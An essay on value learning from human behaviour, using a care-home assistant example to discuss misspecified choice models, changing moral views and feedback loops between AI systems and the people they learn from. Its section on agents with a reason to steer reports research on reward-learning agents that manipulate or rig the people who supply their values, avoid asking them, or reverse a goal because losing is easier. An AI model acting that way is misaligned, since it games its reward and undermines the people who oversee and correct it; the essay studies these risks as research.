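When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to generate the diner's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three strange explanations needs only a few more lines than that, so they are among the simplest available. A preference for simplicity can't rule out reversed values either. If we take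 the sensible explanation, reverse the diner's values and change the planner so that it aims for the worst option instead of the best, the result predicts the same behaviour and is about as short.

The proofs depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the strange ones, mainly because it must contain every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's values would have to include the size of these effects and the reasons for them.

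An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, and can't get them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and leave open how many are necessary. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when a friend is acting against her own interests.

Even an ordinary AI system, such as the care-home assistant, can make this mistake. If it treats whatever the staff do as what they value, it assumes that people act on their values perfectly, and it will mistake every rushed shower for a considered preference.

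### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Suppose the developer does supply an assumption, such as the Boltzmann model. It will be wrong to some degree, because people don't choose by a formula. One would hope that a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that nobody can count on this. In their set-up, the learner has unlimited data and settles on values that satisfy:

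assumed choice model (inferred values) = real choice process (true values)

The distance between the inferred and true values is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank every way of behaving in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated.

An observer who estimates behaviour from a finite log cannot avoid small errors. One result is that, for any choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, including Boltzmann's, an arbitrarily small error in behaviour can correspond to a distance close to 1 between values. In the café, customers for whom returning the change has a net value of 0.01 return it 50.25% of the time, and those for whom it has a net value of −0.01 return it 49.75% of the time. An assistant that always takes the better option would act in opposite ways on these two values, although the customers' behaviour differs by only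 half a percentage point.

The learner also has no guarantee of keeping the error below 0.5 if it is wrong by any amount, however small, about how much people discount the future. Suppose a carer counts anything one step later at 0.90 of its value, and the learner assumes 0.91. Under one strange hypothesis, she gains 910 for entering Mrs Hale's room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the assumed rate the loss counts as 910, so the two cancel, and nothing she does is evidence against the hypothesis. At her real rate the loss counts as only 900, so anyone who adopted these values and discounted as she does would gain 10 from each visit and go in and out of the room all day. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a learner that is slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

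Assuming the wrong β is harmless when β is one unknown number, because all the inferred values are then too large or too small by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. This is less reassuring if carers choose more erratically at the end of a night shift than at the start, because β then varies. The assumed β mattered a great deal in the example of the comforting lies because the assistant had two fixed hypotheses and only a few observations.

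These worst-case results show that badly wrong values can fit the data, not that a real learner will usually pick them. A learner designed to favor modest rewards would reject both the 910 and the 1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates may avoid some of the problems, but the restriction must not exclude the true values, which is hard to ensure without knowing them. They also suggest that a weaker measure of distance, or a definition of robustness based on probabilities, might give milder results. The cooking experiment by Oliveira and colleagues recovered a plausible difference between two groups of real players, but without knowing the players' true values, nobody could tell how far off the inferred ones were.

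These results are more troubling than Berk's theorem. The learner in that theorem could make poor predictions that someone might notice, but here the learner can fit the data perfectly.

### Asking people as well as watching them

An obvious remedy is to ask the customers what they think is right. In the café example, 90% say that the change should go back, so the moral weight is 2.2 and the pull must be 1.8.

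However, the assistant has to treat the answers and the actions as evidence of different things. If the software adds the answers to the same log as the actions, the one-number model settles at the average of all the entries. One answer for every nine actions moves it from 60% to 63%. To reach 85%, five-sixths of the entries would have to be answers.

People's answers are also affected by their wish to sound honest. If that wish adds 1.0 in favour of saying "give it back", the moral weight is only 1.2 and the pull towards keeping the money is 0.8. Answers also depend on how much detail the question gives. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people progressively more information about the imagined shocks, and their answers moved closer to what people did in the real situation. The fuller description may have made the answers better informed, in which case a developer should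 trust the more detailed question, or it may have made the money more tempting, in which case she should trust the less detailed one.

Asking about principles instead of cases may not help her avoid this. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people who endorsed impartial concern for everyone, or who accepted harming some to help others, were not reliably more sensitive to consequences in specific dilemmas. An assistant that learned only people's principles could misjudge what they would say about Mrs Hale.

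Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* is a forum post about learning human values well enough to act better than people do. A commenter suggested that an AI first learn how people would like their lives to go while they work out their values, perhaps with time, company and protection from pressure. It would then learn their values only from lives that met those conditions. Shah answered that this assumes people may be wrong in everything they do, but not in what they say about how they want to live. He thought this better than most assumptions about human error, and possibly good enough, but said it could still fail. For instance, people say they don't want an AI to influence their values, yet they might be better off if they let one argue with them. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go.

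Praise and blame don't measure the same thing as interviews, though they seem easier to collect because people give them without being interviewed. In *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024), 150 Americans named one act that is a duty and one that goes beyond duty, then rated both from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Duty | Beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
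| People should do it | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Praise for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 |

An assistant that took praise as a measure of obligation would rank these acts in the wrong order, concluding that staying an hour after a shift to sit with Mrs Hale is more of a duty than knocking before entering her room. Blame is a better guide. Its correlation with "people should do it" was 0.22 for duties and 0.40 for acts beyond duty, compared with −0.08 and 0.15 for praise. Even 0.40 is modest, though the correlations for duties may be low partly because the ratings of duties were bunched near the top of the scale.

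In further studies, participants who learned that people in an unfamiliar place praised an act inferred that the act was less common and less required there. So a learner can use praise if, like people, it takes praise as a sign that someone exceeded what others expected. It then needs to know what they expected, which again the log of actions doesn't record.

The algorithm for societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues already uses stated preferences instead of conduct, but those preferences came from simulated people, who had no reason to make themselves look good.

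### Learning the weaknesses too

If temptation and haste distort what people do, a learner could try to model these influences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to do this. Researchers can add details of human choice to the model by hand or have the system learn them from data.

Adding details by hand requires knowing how the weakness works. In Brno, 62% of customers returned an extra 20 crowns in change and 80% returned an extra 100, so the net value of returning the money rose from 0.5 to 1.4. A developer might reasonably assume that the temptation to keep the money grows with the amount, while the moral weight of returning it stays fixed. Under that assumption, the figures can only mean that the customers would rather have less money.

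Procházka and colleagues offer more sensible explanations. Keeping a larger sum may do more damage to a person's image of herself as honest. Keeping it is also harder to pass off as an oversight, and the sum is easier to notice, although they doubt that inattention is the main cause. Each explanation implies something different for the learner. If the cause is self-image, the moral weight of keeping the money grows with the sum. If it is the risk of discovery, the temptation to keep the money shrinks as the sum grows. If it is inattention, some of those who kept 20 crowns never made a choice, and the learner should not count their entries.

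Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies if the system must learn people's weaknesses from the same actions alone, but this approach can work with an added assumption. They describe earlier research that inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also describe a promising attempt that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. Starting near rationality rules out the possibility that a diner wants the reverse of everything she does. But it also favours the view that people mostly want what they usually do. In the Israeli restaurant, that would mean that the diners want to keep the change.

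A pretrained model may already have the missing assumption. Human records contain many explanations that someone knew better but gave in, or that a carer would have waited if she'd had the time. These explanations express the shared judgements about human error that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. In the study of witnesses to a crime, models predicted that people would fall short of what is right, which is some evidence that models learn these judgements.

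This knowledge affects the assistant's values only if the learning rule uses it. Under the rule for learning in small steps, an assistant whose predictions leave out temptation settles at a value of 0.4 in the café, however much the model knows about human weakness. If the prediction includes a pull of size t, the moral weight m settles where:

m = 0.4 + t

The moral weight is the 0.4 from the log plus the pretrained model's estimate. The correct estimate, 1.8, gives the correct moral weight of 2.2. An estimate of 1.0 gives 1.4, which corresponds to 80% of customers thinking that the change should go back. Any error in the estimate produces an equal error in the moral weight, and data from more customers will not reveal it.

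People sometimes misjudge how strong a temptation is, so an AI may not learn this well from their records. Before running the shock experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues described it to 88 other people and asked what would happen, and 74% expected people to keep less money when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary. People also differ on what counts as a weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

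An assistant that knows about human weakness can also use it to explain away behaviour it should learn from. In the second of the two towns described earlier, people on reflection approve of going ahead with 50 of 100 refused showers, while the assistant starts at 14. Suppose the staff act on their views and go ahead in 50 cases, but the assistant blames haste and assumes a pull of 1.8 towards getting the shower done. It will then calculate that their real moral view favours going ahead in 14 cases, the same number it started with, and every new entry in the log will seem to confirm that it was right about them.

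## When people's moral views change

Suppose the care-home staff start the year thinking that honesty with Mrs Hale matters about as much as sparing her pain. By December they think it matters a good deal more, and the weight they would give honesty on reflection has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. An assistant could then be called "stable" either because it ends the year at 0.8, and so has stayed close to the staff, or because it ends the year at 0.5, and so has stayed close to what they thought in January.

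The stability argument holds only if people's views change slowly compared with how fast the agent updates, because an agent that follows people takes time to catch up.

### How far behind a following agent falls

In the one-number model, let the weight on honesty that the staff's choices express rise by v between one observation and the next, with no anchor and no noise. At learning rate r, the gap between that weight and the assistant's changes like this:

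new gap = (1 − r) × old gap + v

The gap settles where each update removes as much as the staff's movement adds, so that r × gap = v:

gap = v/r

If the staff's view moves by v = 0.001 per observation and r = 0.1, the assistant trails them by 0.01. It therefore holds the view they held 1/r observations ago, which is ten in this case. This delay is the same however fast their view is moving.

Ten observations may take a few days or most of a year to collect. The assistant is barely out of date about showers if residents refuse them every day, but it is ten months behind on bed rails if the staff decide about those once a month.

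A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the assistant follow noise. If single choices vary around the staff's view with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the two errors combine like this at v = 0.001:

| Learning rate r | Lag | Spread from noise | Typical error, √(lag² + spread²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.101 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
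| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

For small r, the rate with the lowest typical error is roughly:

best r = cube root of (4v² / variance of the signal)

This gives a rate of 0.046 here. If the staff's views changed a tenth as fast, the rate would be 0.01. A developer therefore has to guess how quickly people will change their minds before she can set the rate well, and a rate that suits a decade when views change slowly will be too slow if they start to change quickly.

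An anchor makes the assistant follow the staff only partway. With r = 0.1 and an anchor of strength k = 0.05, it moves at two-thirds of the staff's speed, because r/(r + k) is 2/3. After 300 observations the staff have moved from 0.5 to 0.8, and the assistant has reached 0.70. The gap is 0.10 and will keep growing as long as the staff keep moving.

### Changed minds and wavering answers

The model treats the average signal as the staff's moral view. But people also give different answers to the same moral question for no good reason. To find out how often, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

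Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

When participants saw the same pair of patients more than once, they departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

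These figures don't measure only change over time, because a participant who gave two different answers within one 22-minute session also counts as unstable. The measure also ignores the order of answers. If one person answers A, A, A, A, B, B over three sessions and another answers A, B, A, A, B, A, both depart from their usual answer a third of the time, but only the first seems to have changed her mind. Even her pattern could be chance, since two stray answers placed at random among six would both fall in the last session one time in 15.

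Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise, partly because people were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. But under the Boltzmann choice model, a person whose values never change would also be less consistent on difficult pairs. With β = 1, she would depart from her usual answer 6% of the time when one patient's claim was stronger by 2.75, and 20% of the time when it was stronger by 1.4. The whole range of instability in the study could therefore arise without anyone's values changing.

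A second measure gives somewhat better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate decision model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on new pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which random wavering would not explain. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and tiredness or practice could also produce it.

Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures and compared the 153 who were unstable on both with the 147 who were stable on both. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was only 5 points for a small language model trained on everybody's choices, but that model did worse for all groups. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with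 the number of questions since training.

Keswani and colleagues want an AI to learn from legitimate changes in people's moral views, such as those that come from more experience and reflection, and to ignore changes that come from fatigue or wandering attention. An AI often can't tell the two apart from people's choices alone. For example, participants with steady answers came to rely more heavily on the feature they already weighted most. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case an AI should learn from their early sessions, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the late ones.

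Existing training methods don't resolve this. Some give recent choices more weight and others tolerate noisy answers, so a developer has to know why people's choices changed before picking a method. The researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This should help, although participants who relied on few features tended to claim they used more.

The study lasted days and used hypothetical patients, so it can't show how far moral views move over years. Waiting longer would help the assistant ignore a bad week, but not a lasting change in the carers' choices that doesn't reflect their moral views. If the home is short-staffed for two years, their choices may shift for that whole time without any change in what they would consider right if they were properly rested.

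### Nine centuries of moral change

Larger changes in moral views take longer than any experiment, so Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to reproduce them from 38 gigabytes of historical text, nearly all in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century, they trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 further on that century's writing, to stand in for the people of the time. They then turned each model's answers to a large set of moral questions into a profile of 19 numbers, covering matters such as deception and loyalty to one's group.

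A separate model, the agent, then goes through the centuries in order and learns from each stand-in's preferences. The benchmark sets it three tasks:

- **Follow** rewards the agent for having a profile close to that of the current century.
- **Predict** gives extra credit for being close to later centuries.
- **Coevolve** lets the stand-in learn from the agent too, and measures how close the stand-in comes to the later centuries.

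The simplest agents retrain on current preferences at every step. Others extend the trend in past preferences and train on the forecast. The best score of each kind of agent was:

| Agent | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on current preferences | 7.0 | 31.7 | 38.6 |
| Forecasts one century ahead | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Forecasts two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

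Forecasting gave almost no advantage, even on the task designed to reward it. The training algorithm mattered more. Every agent trained with DPO scored between 6.6 and 7.0 on Follow, while those trained with reinforcement learning from a separate scoring model scored between 0.6 and 6.8. Qiu and colleagues attribute such low scores mostly to repeated training, which destroyed the agent's ability to follow instructions. They describe all these results as exploratory.

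The high scores on Follow may also be weak evidence that the agents can follow changing values, because some of the values hardly changed. The stand-ins for all nine centuries had similar profiles on basic moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these parts of morality really have been stable. But every stand-in began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and the tendency to revert towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues found could keep a thirteenth-century model's values rather modern. An agent that never learned anything might score well against such similar stand-ins, and the published comparison doesn't include one. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

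### Should an AI built in 1500 have followed its neighbours?

Qiu and colleagues wanted agents to do more than follow current opinion, because an agent that matches the views of its time shares that time's moral blind spots. Campolo's case of an AI built in 1500, among people who accept witch hunts, is a hard test for every agent described so far. In an example with invented figures, approval of witch hunts rises for a century and then collapses. One agent keeps its values from 1500, another matches current opinion, and a third extends the last century's change in a straight line for another hundred years.

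| Year | People's approval | Agent that stays | Agent that follows | Agent that forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1600 | 80% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 1700 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1800 | 5% | 60% | 5% | 0% |

None of the agents opposes witch hunts in 1500. The agent that stays is the least bad in 1600 and by far the worst in 1800. In 1600 the forecaster supports witch hunts more than the people around it do, but in 1700 it is ahead of its time. Real trends also reverse. In Qiu and colleagues' texts, religion was most prominent in the sixteenth century and declined sharply after the seventeenth, so anyone who had projected the earlier rise forward would have missed the decline.

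The best argument for letting an AI's values follow people's is that societies tend to correct themselves. The book *Moral Teleology* defends the view that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement, at least when the right institutions support them. If so, an AI that follows people's values will eventually share in the improvement, and nobody has to decide in advance what that improvement will be. Following also limits the damage a developer can do by being confident in the wrong values. Someone in 1500 who built an AI to overrule their neighbours' moral views might have opposed witch hunts, but might just as easily have thought the neighbours too lenient towards suspected witches.

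Even if people's moral views eventually improve, that doesn't help a woman on trial for witchcraft in 1600. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think humanity's moral record is bad enough that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They add that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead. *Safe AI and moral AI* uses a deliberately broad definition that counts an AI as moral if its makers trained it to imitate commonsense moral judgements, and it treats safety separately. An AI that imitated the commonsense judgements of 1500 could be moral by that definition and still endanger anyone whose neighbours accused them of witchcraft.

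Campolo says he is trying to solve the same problem for the twenty-first century, which presumably has blind spots of its own. His solution is an agent that reasons about morality for itself. He points out that people already do this. Some worry about the suffering of wild snakes and insects, although these animals tend to repel us, and he thinks this concern depends heavily on our ability to reason and generalise. An agent that only follows people has to wait for them to do such reasoning first.

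Some of the disagreement goes away if the agent follows people's reflective judgement instead of their current opinion. A villager might support a witch hunt because she wants to protect children and thinks witches kill them by magic. An agent with the same aim and better evidence about magic would oppose the hunt without giving up any of her values. This works only where the mistake is about facts. If she would still want the accused woman dead after learning that magic doesn't exist, the agent has to choose between following her and opposing her.

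The choice between following changes in people's moral views and judging independently depends on whether most changes are improvements, and on whether anyone can identify the exceptions more reliably than people at the time. If societies usually improve and nobody can reliably identify the exceptions, following is the safer policy. The witch-hunt case seems to favour independence partly because we already know which side was right.

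### Telling the agent's drift from people's change

To find out whether the agent's values or the people's have changed, a developer can adapt Keswani and colleagues' use of repeated cases. At regular intervals, she puts the same set of cases to the agent and to a new panel of people. She compares the agent's answers with its earlier ones, the panel's answers with those of earlier panels, and the agent's answers with the panel's.

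For example, the care home writes 100 cases and, on the first day, asks the assistant and two separate panels to judge them. The panels' majority verdicts differ on 5 cases even though no time has passed, so chance alone produces a difference of about 5. The assistant's verdicts differ from the first panel's on 8. A year later, the home repeats the exercise with a new panel and counts the cases on which verdicts differ.

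| What happened | Assistant, then and now | People, then and now | Assistant and people now |
|---|---|---|---|
| People changed and the assistant followed | 20 | 21 | 9 |
| The assistant drifted alone | 20 | 6 | 24 |
| People changed and the assistant stayed | 1 | 21 | 24 |
| Both changed, in different ways | 20 | 21 | 35 |

All three comparisons are necessary. A current gap of 24 could mean that the assistant drifted or that it stayed the same while people changed. A change of 20 in the assistant's own verdicts could be drift or a change the staff would want.

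Each panel needs new people because judging the same cases repeatedly can change how people judge them, as may have happened in the kidney study. But panels of different people will also differ by chance. If 60% of the public approve of an action, about 6% of panels of 50 people will show a majority against it. Larger panels reduce this problem. The home should also recruit every panel in the same way, or a change in who takes part will look like a change in people's moral views. It also has to keep the cases out of the assistant's training data, or the assistant could learn to match people's judgments on those cases while its values drift from theirs everywhere else.

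The method can't show who is right, or whether people's views changed on their own or because of the assistant. Identifying the cause would require a comparison with people who don't use the assistant.

Asking panel members for their reasons can help distinguish a considered change of view from random variation. Suppose the new panel is much less willing than the old one to tell Mrs Hale that her husband has died. If its members explain that she forgets the news within minutes but stays distressed all afternoon, which the first panel didn't know, the verdict has probably changed for a good reason. If they offer no new reason and half of them have just come off a night shift, the home should ask another panel before letting the assistant learn from the result.

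## When the agent changes the people it learns from

Repeated panels can show that the care-home staff have changed their minds, but not whether the assistant caused the change. The worked models so far have left out the assistant's influence on the carers, who see its rankings. A carer who sees the comforting lie ranked first on the tablet every morning for a year may come to think it is the right thing to say to Mrs Hale. The assistant would then be training on the carer's choices, which partly reflect its own values.

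### Two learners that meet partway

Take the one-number model without an anchor. As before, a is the weight the assistant gives to honesty and h is the weight that the carers' choices express. Now let the carers also move a fraction c of the way towards the assistant at each step:

new a = a + r(h − a)

new h = h + c(a − h)

The gap between them shrinks by the factor 1 − r − c at every step. What the assistant gains and the carers lose always balances in such a way that c × a + r × h stays constant, which determines where they meet:

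a = h = (c a0 + r h0)/(c + r)

Suppose the assistant starts at 0.6 and the carers at 0.8, with r = 0.1 and c = 0.025. They meet at (0.015 + 0.08)/0.125 = 0.76.

| Observations | Assistant | Carers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

After 50 observations, the assistant and the staff agree, but this doesn't show that the assistant kept to the staff's original views, because the staff's views have changed too.

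A low learning rate makes this worse. Without influence, a lower rate only delayed the assistant's arrival at 0.8, but here it changes where the assistant ends up. At r = 0.01, the assistant and the carers meet at 0.66, because the carers now move more than the assistant does.

Small errors also behave differently when the carers follow the assistant. Suppose the software consistently reads the carers' weight on honesty as 0.02 higher than it is, perhaps because it doesn't account for a manager having told some of them to be frank. If the carers ignore the tablet, the assistant settles at 0.82 and stays 0.02 too high. If they follow it with c = 0.025, the assistant stays slightly above them and they keep moving up towards it. The gap between them settles at 0.016, and both rise by 0.025 × 0.016 = 0.0004 with every observation. After 500 observations both are above 0.95, and the equations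 set no upper limit, although the scale itself ends at 1. A developer who monitors only the gap would see a smaller one here than in the harmless case where the carers ignore the tablet.

Carers usually have other influences on their views, such as relatives, training courses and their own experience of Mrs Hale's face when she hears the news. Let these pull them back towards their original view with strength p:

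new h = h + c(a − h) + p(h0 − h)

If the software reads their choices correctly, any p above zero eventually brings both the carers and the assistant back to 0.8. If it misreads them, the carers settle at h0 + 0.02 × c/p. For p = 0.01 that is 0.85, and the assistant settles at 0.87, so an error of 0.02 has grown to 0.07. For p = 0.002 the formula gives 1.05, which is off the scale. An independent pull has to be reasonably strong compared with the assistant's influence to limit the drift much, and it is probably weakest in people who consult the assistant about everything.

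This illustration uses invented numbers. Real people don't move a constant fraction of the way towards advice, and some move away from it. But influence on moral conduct is real. In the cooking experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, players shared more after a computer program had helped them, though this was only in a one-minute game and may not have changed their views on generosity.

A care home could look for both effects by hiding the ranking on randomly chosen mornings. If carers choose differently only when they can see the ranking, they are deferring to the tablet. If their choices on the hidden mornings also shift over the months, but choices in a similar home without the assistant don't, the assistant has probably changed what the carers think.

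### When retraining settles

Researchers study a more general form of this loop under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed what happens when a developer deploys a model, collects data from the people it now affects, trains a new model on those data and repeats the process. They call a model stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment yields the same model.

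They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

sensitivity < curvature / smoothness

Sensitivity is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. Curvature is a lower limit on how sharply the training loss bends upwards around its minimum, and smoothness is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. For a model that predicts one number and minimises squared error, curvature and smoothness are equal, so sensitivity must be below 1 to guarantee that retraining settles. For example, if the assistant's weight on honesty rises by 0.1, the weight in the carers' choices must rise by less than 0.1. Perdomo and colleagues found that if any one of their assumptions fails, there are cases where retraining never settles.

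Their theorem covers people who respond only to the current model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But the carers in the two-way model take their changed views into the next round. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) extends the convergence results to populations with that kind of memory.

A settled state need not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example about a biased coin that also applies to the care home. Suppose that without the assistant, carers go ahead with 70% of refused showers on weekdays and 30% at weekends, purely because of the rota. The assistant predicts these rates, and the carers treat its predictions as a guide to what is normal. This moves each original rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%.

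| Assistant | Its prediction for weekdays | What carers then do on weekdays | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable under retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes the assistant from 70% to 74% and then towards 75%, where its predictions exactly match what the carers do. By then, a habit that began as an accident of the rota has become slightly stronger. Nobody thinks that Mrs Hale's refusal counts for less on a Tuesday, but the training loss measures only prediction error, so retraining does not undo the change.

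The last row is more worrying. An assistant with the lowest possible error would exaggerate, because that pushes the carers towards more lopsided choices, which are easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for this solution, but software that took its own influence into account would find it. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and lowest-error models lie close together when influence is weak, but a model close to the lowest error may still be far from what people think is right.

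If people react strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose the tablet shows how often staff tell Mrs Hale the truth. All the carers resolve to be honest when the figure is below half, but relax and lie when it is half or more. An assistant retrained only on the latest data will then alternate between 0 and 100% forever. Abrupt reactions occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites research on public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps once a model's prediction falls below a cutoff. Schools often give extra help to students below such cutoffs.

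Farina and Perdomo found a way to get stability however people react. It uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among all the versions the algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and it becomes more so with more rounds. In the example, an assistant trained on all past data instead of only the latest would hover around 50%. But the hindsight comparison uses the data that the deployed versions brought about, so it can't show that different versions would have led the carers to behave better.

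The independent pull in the two-way model also has a counterpart in this research. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that part of people's response doesn't depend on the model, and calls that part the stable signal. With squared error and a penalty of size d on large values, each round of retraining gives:

new value = (people's own part + b × old value)/(1 + d)

Here b is the strength of the model's influence. If b is positive, retraining settles whenever b is less than 1 + d, so a large enough penalty can control any amount of influence. It settles at:

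people's own part / (1 + d − b)

The guarantee covers the proportions between values, not their size. Suppose the carers' own part is 0.4 for honesty and 0.2 for respecting refusals. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, the assistant settles at 0.8 and 0.4, twice as large but in the same proportion. If the carers are easier to influence about refusals, with b = 0.8 there, respecting refusals settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1.0, which is higher than honesty. Hardt also analyses uneven influence and notes that the stable point may then not keep the original proportions.

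A developer can also use his equations to estimate the influence from three successive versions of the assistant. If its weight on honesty goes from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.65, the second change is half the first, so b is 0.5 if there is no penalty. The carers' own part is 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.35, and the weight will settle at 0.35/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. The calculation fails if the carers changed their minds for reasons of their own between versions.

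Even when the calculation works, the 0.35 has two possible meanings. The carers may really give honesty a weight of 0.35, which the assistant's influence then doubles. Or they may give it 0.70 but split their attention equally between their own view and the tablet. The three versions look the same in both cases, but the final 0.70 is correct only in the second.

### Agents with a reason to steer

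The assistant in these models influences the carers by accident. An agent that plans ahead might influence the people it learns from on purpose, because doing so gets it more reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it, and judges each plan by the reward function it will have learned by the end. Such an agent gets more reward if it learns values that are easy to satisfy.

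Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. Whether the child can manipulate the learning depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be banker or doctor | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
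| Each is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent's actions only help to uncover those facts. It is riggable if the agent's way of acting changes the reward function it can expect to learn on average. With a riggable process, an agent may accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father.

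An unriggable process can also go wrong. In another example, a coin decides whether an agent should try to win a chess game as White or as Black, and the agent can reverse the goal, so that it plays the same side but tries to make its opponent win. The odds of each goal stay at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

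Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the parents example. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the standard agent could work that out, so it avoided asking them. Without their answer, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 points by its own estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward function. Similarly, a care home assistant that finds punctuality easier to achieve than calm residents might interview only carers who are running late, or stop asking about refusals.

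Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the reward to what people would have said if the agent had never influenced them. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. In the grid test, an agent with a fixed hypothetical rule (the right career is the one the mother would name) went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and earned a reward of 0.9.

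This creates problems for an agent that is supposed to go on learning. Once the carers have worked with the assistant for five years, nobody knows what they would have thought without it. The designers also have to define in advance exactly what counts as asking someone. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, yet a care home would want to be able to correct its assistant.

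An agent that rates a future by how much the people in it like it has a reason to change those people. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) instead proposes an agent that rates futures by the values of people as they are now. The agent builds a model of each living person, shows the modelled person a simulation of the future and records their score for it, between 0 and 1. It then combines everyone's scores, giving extra weight to improvements for those who are worst off. The agent counts only people alive now, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Anyone missing from the model because of death counts as 0.

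Hibbard also wants the agent to relearn people's values regularly so that it doesn't go on serving outdated ones. He compares serving outdated values to running today's world on the prejudices of past centuries. The agent doesn't decide whether to relearn, so it can't refuse the update because of its current values. But by the time it relearns, its earlier actions may already have affected the people it learns from. The design removes a motive for changing them but doesn't reduce the accidental influence in the two-way model. It also requires a detailed model of every person, which Hibbard calls very intrusive, and its calculations are so large that any real system could only approximate them.

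### Whose values should judge the change

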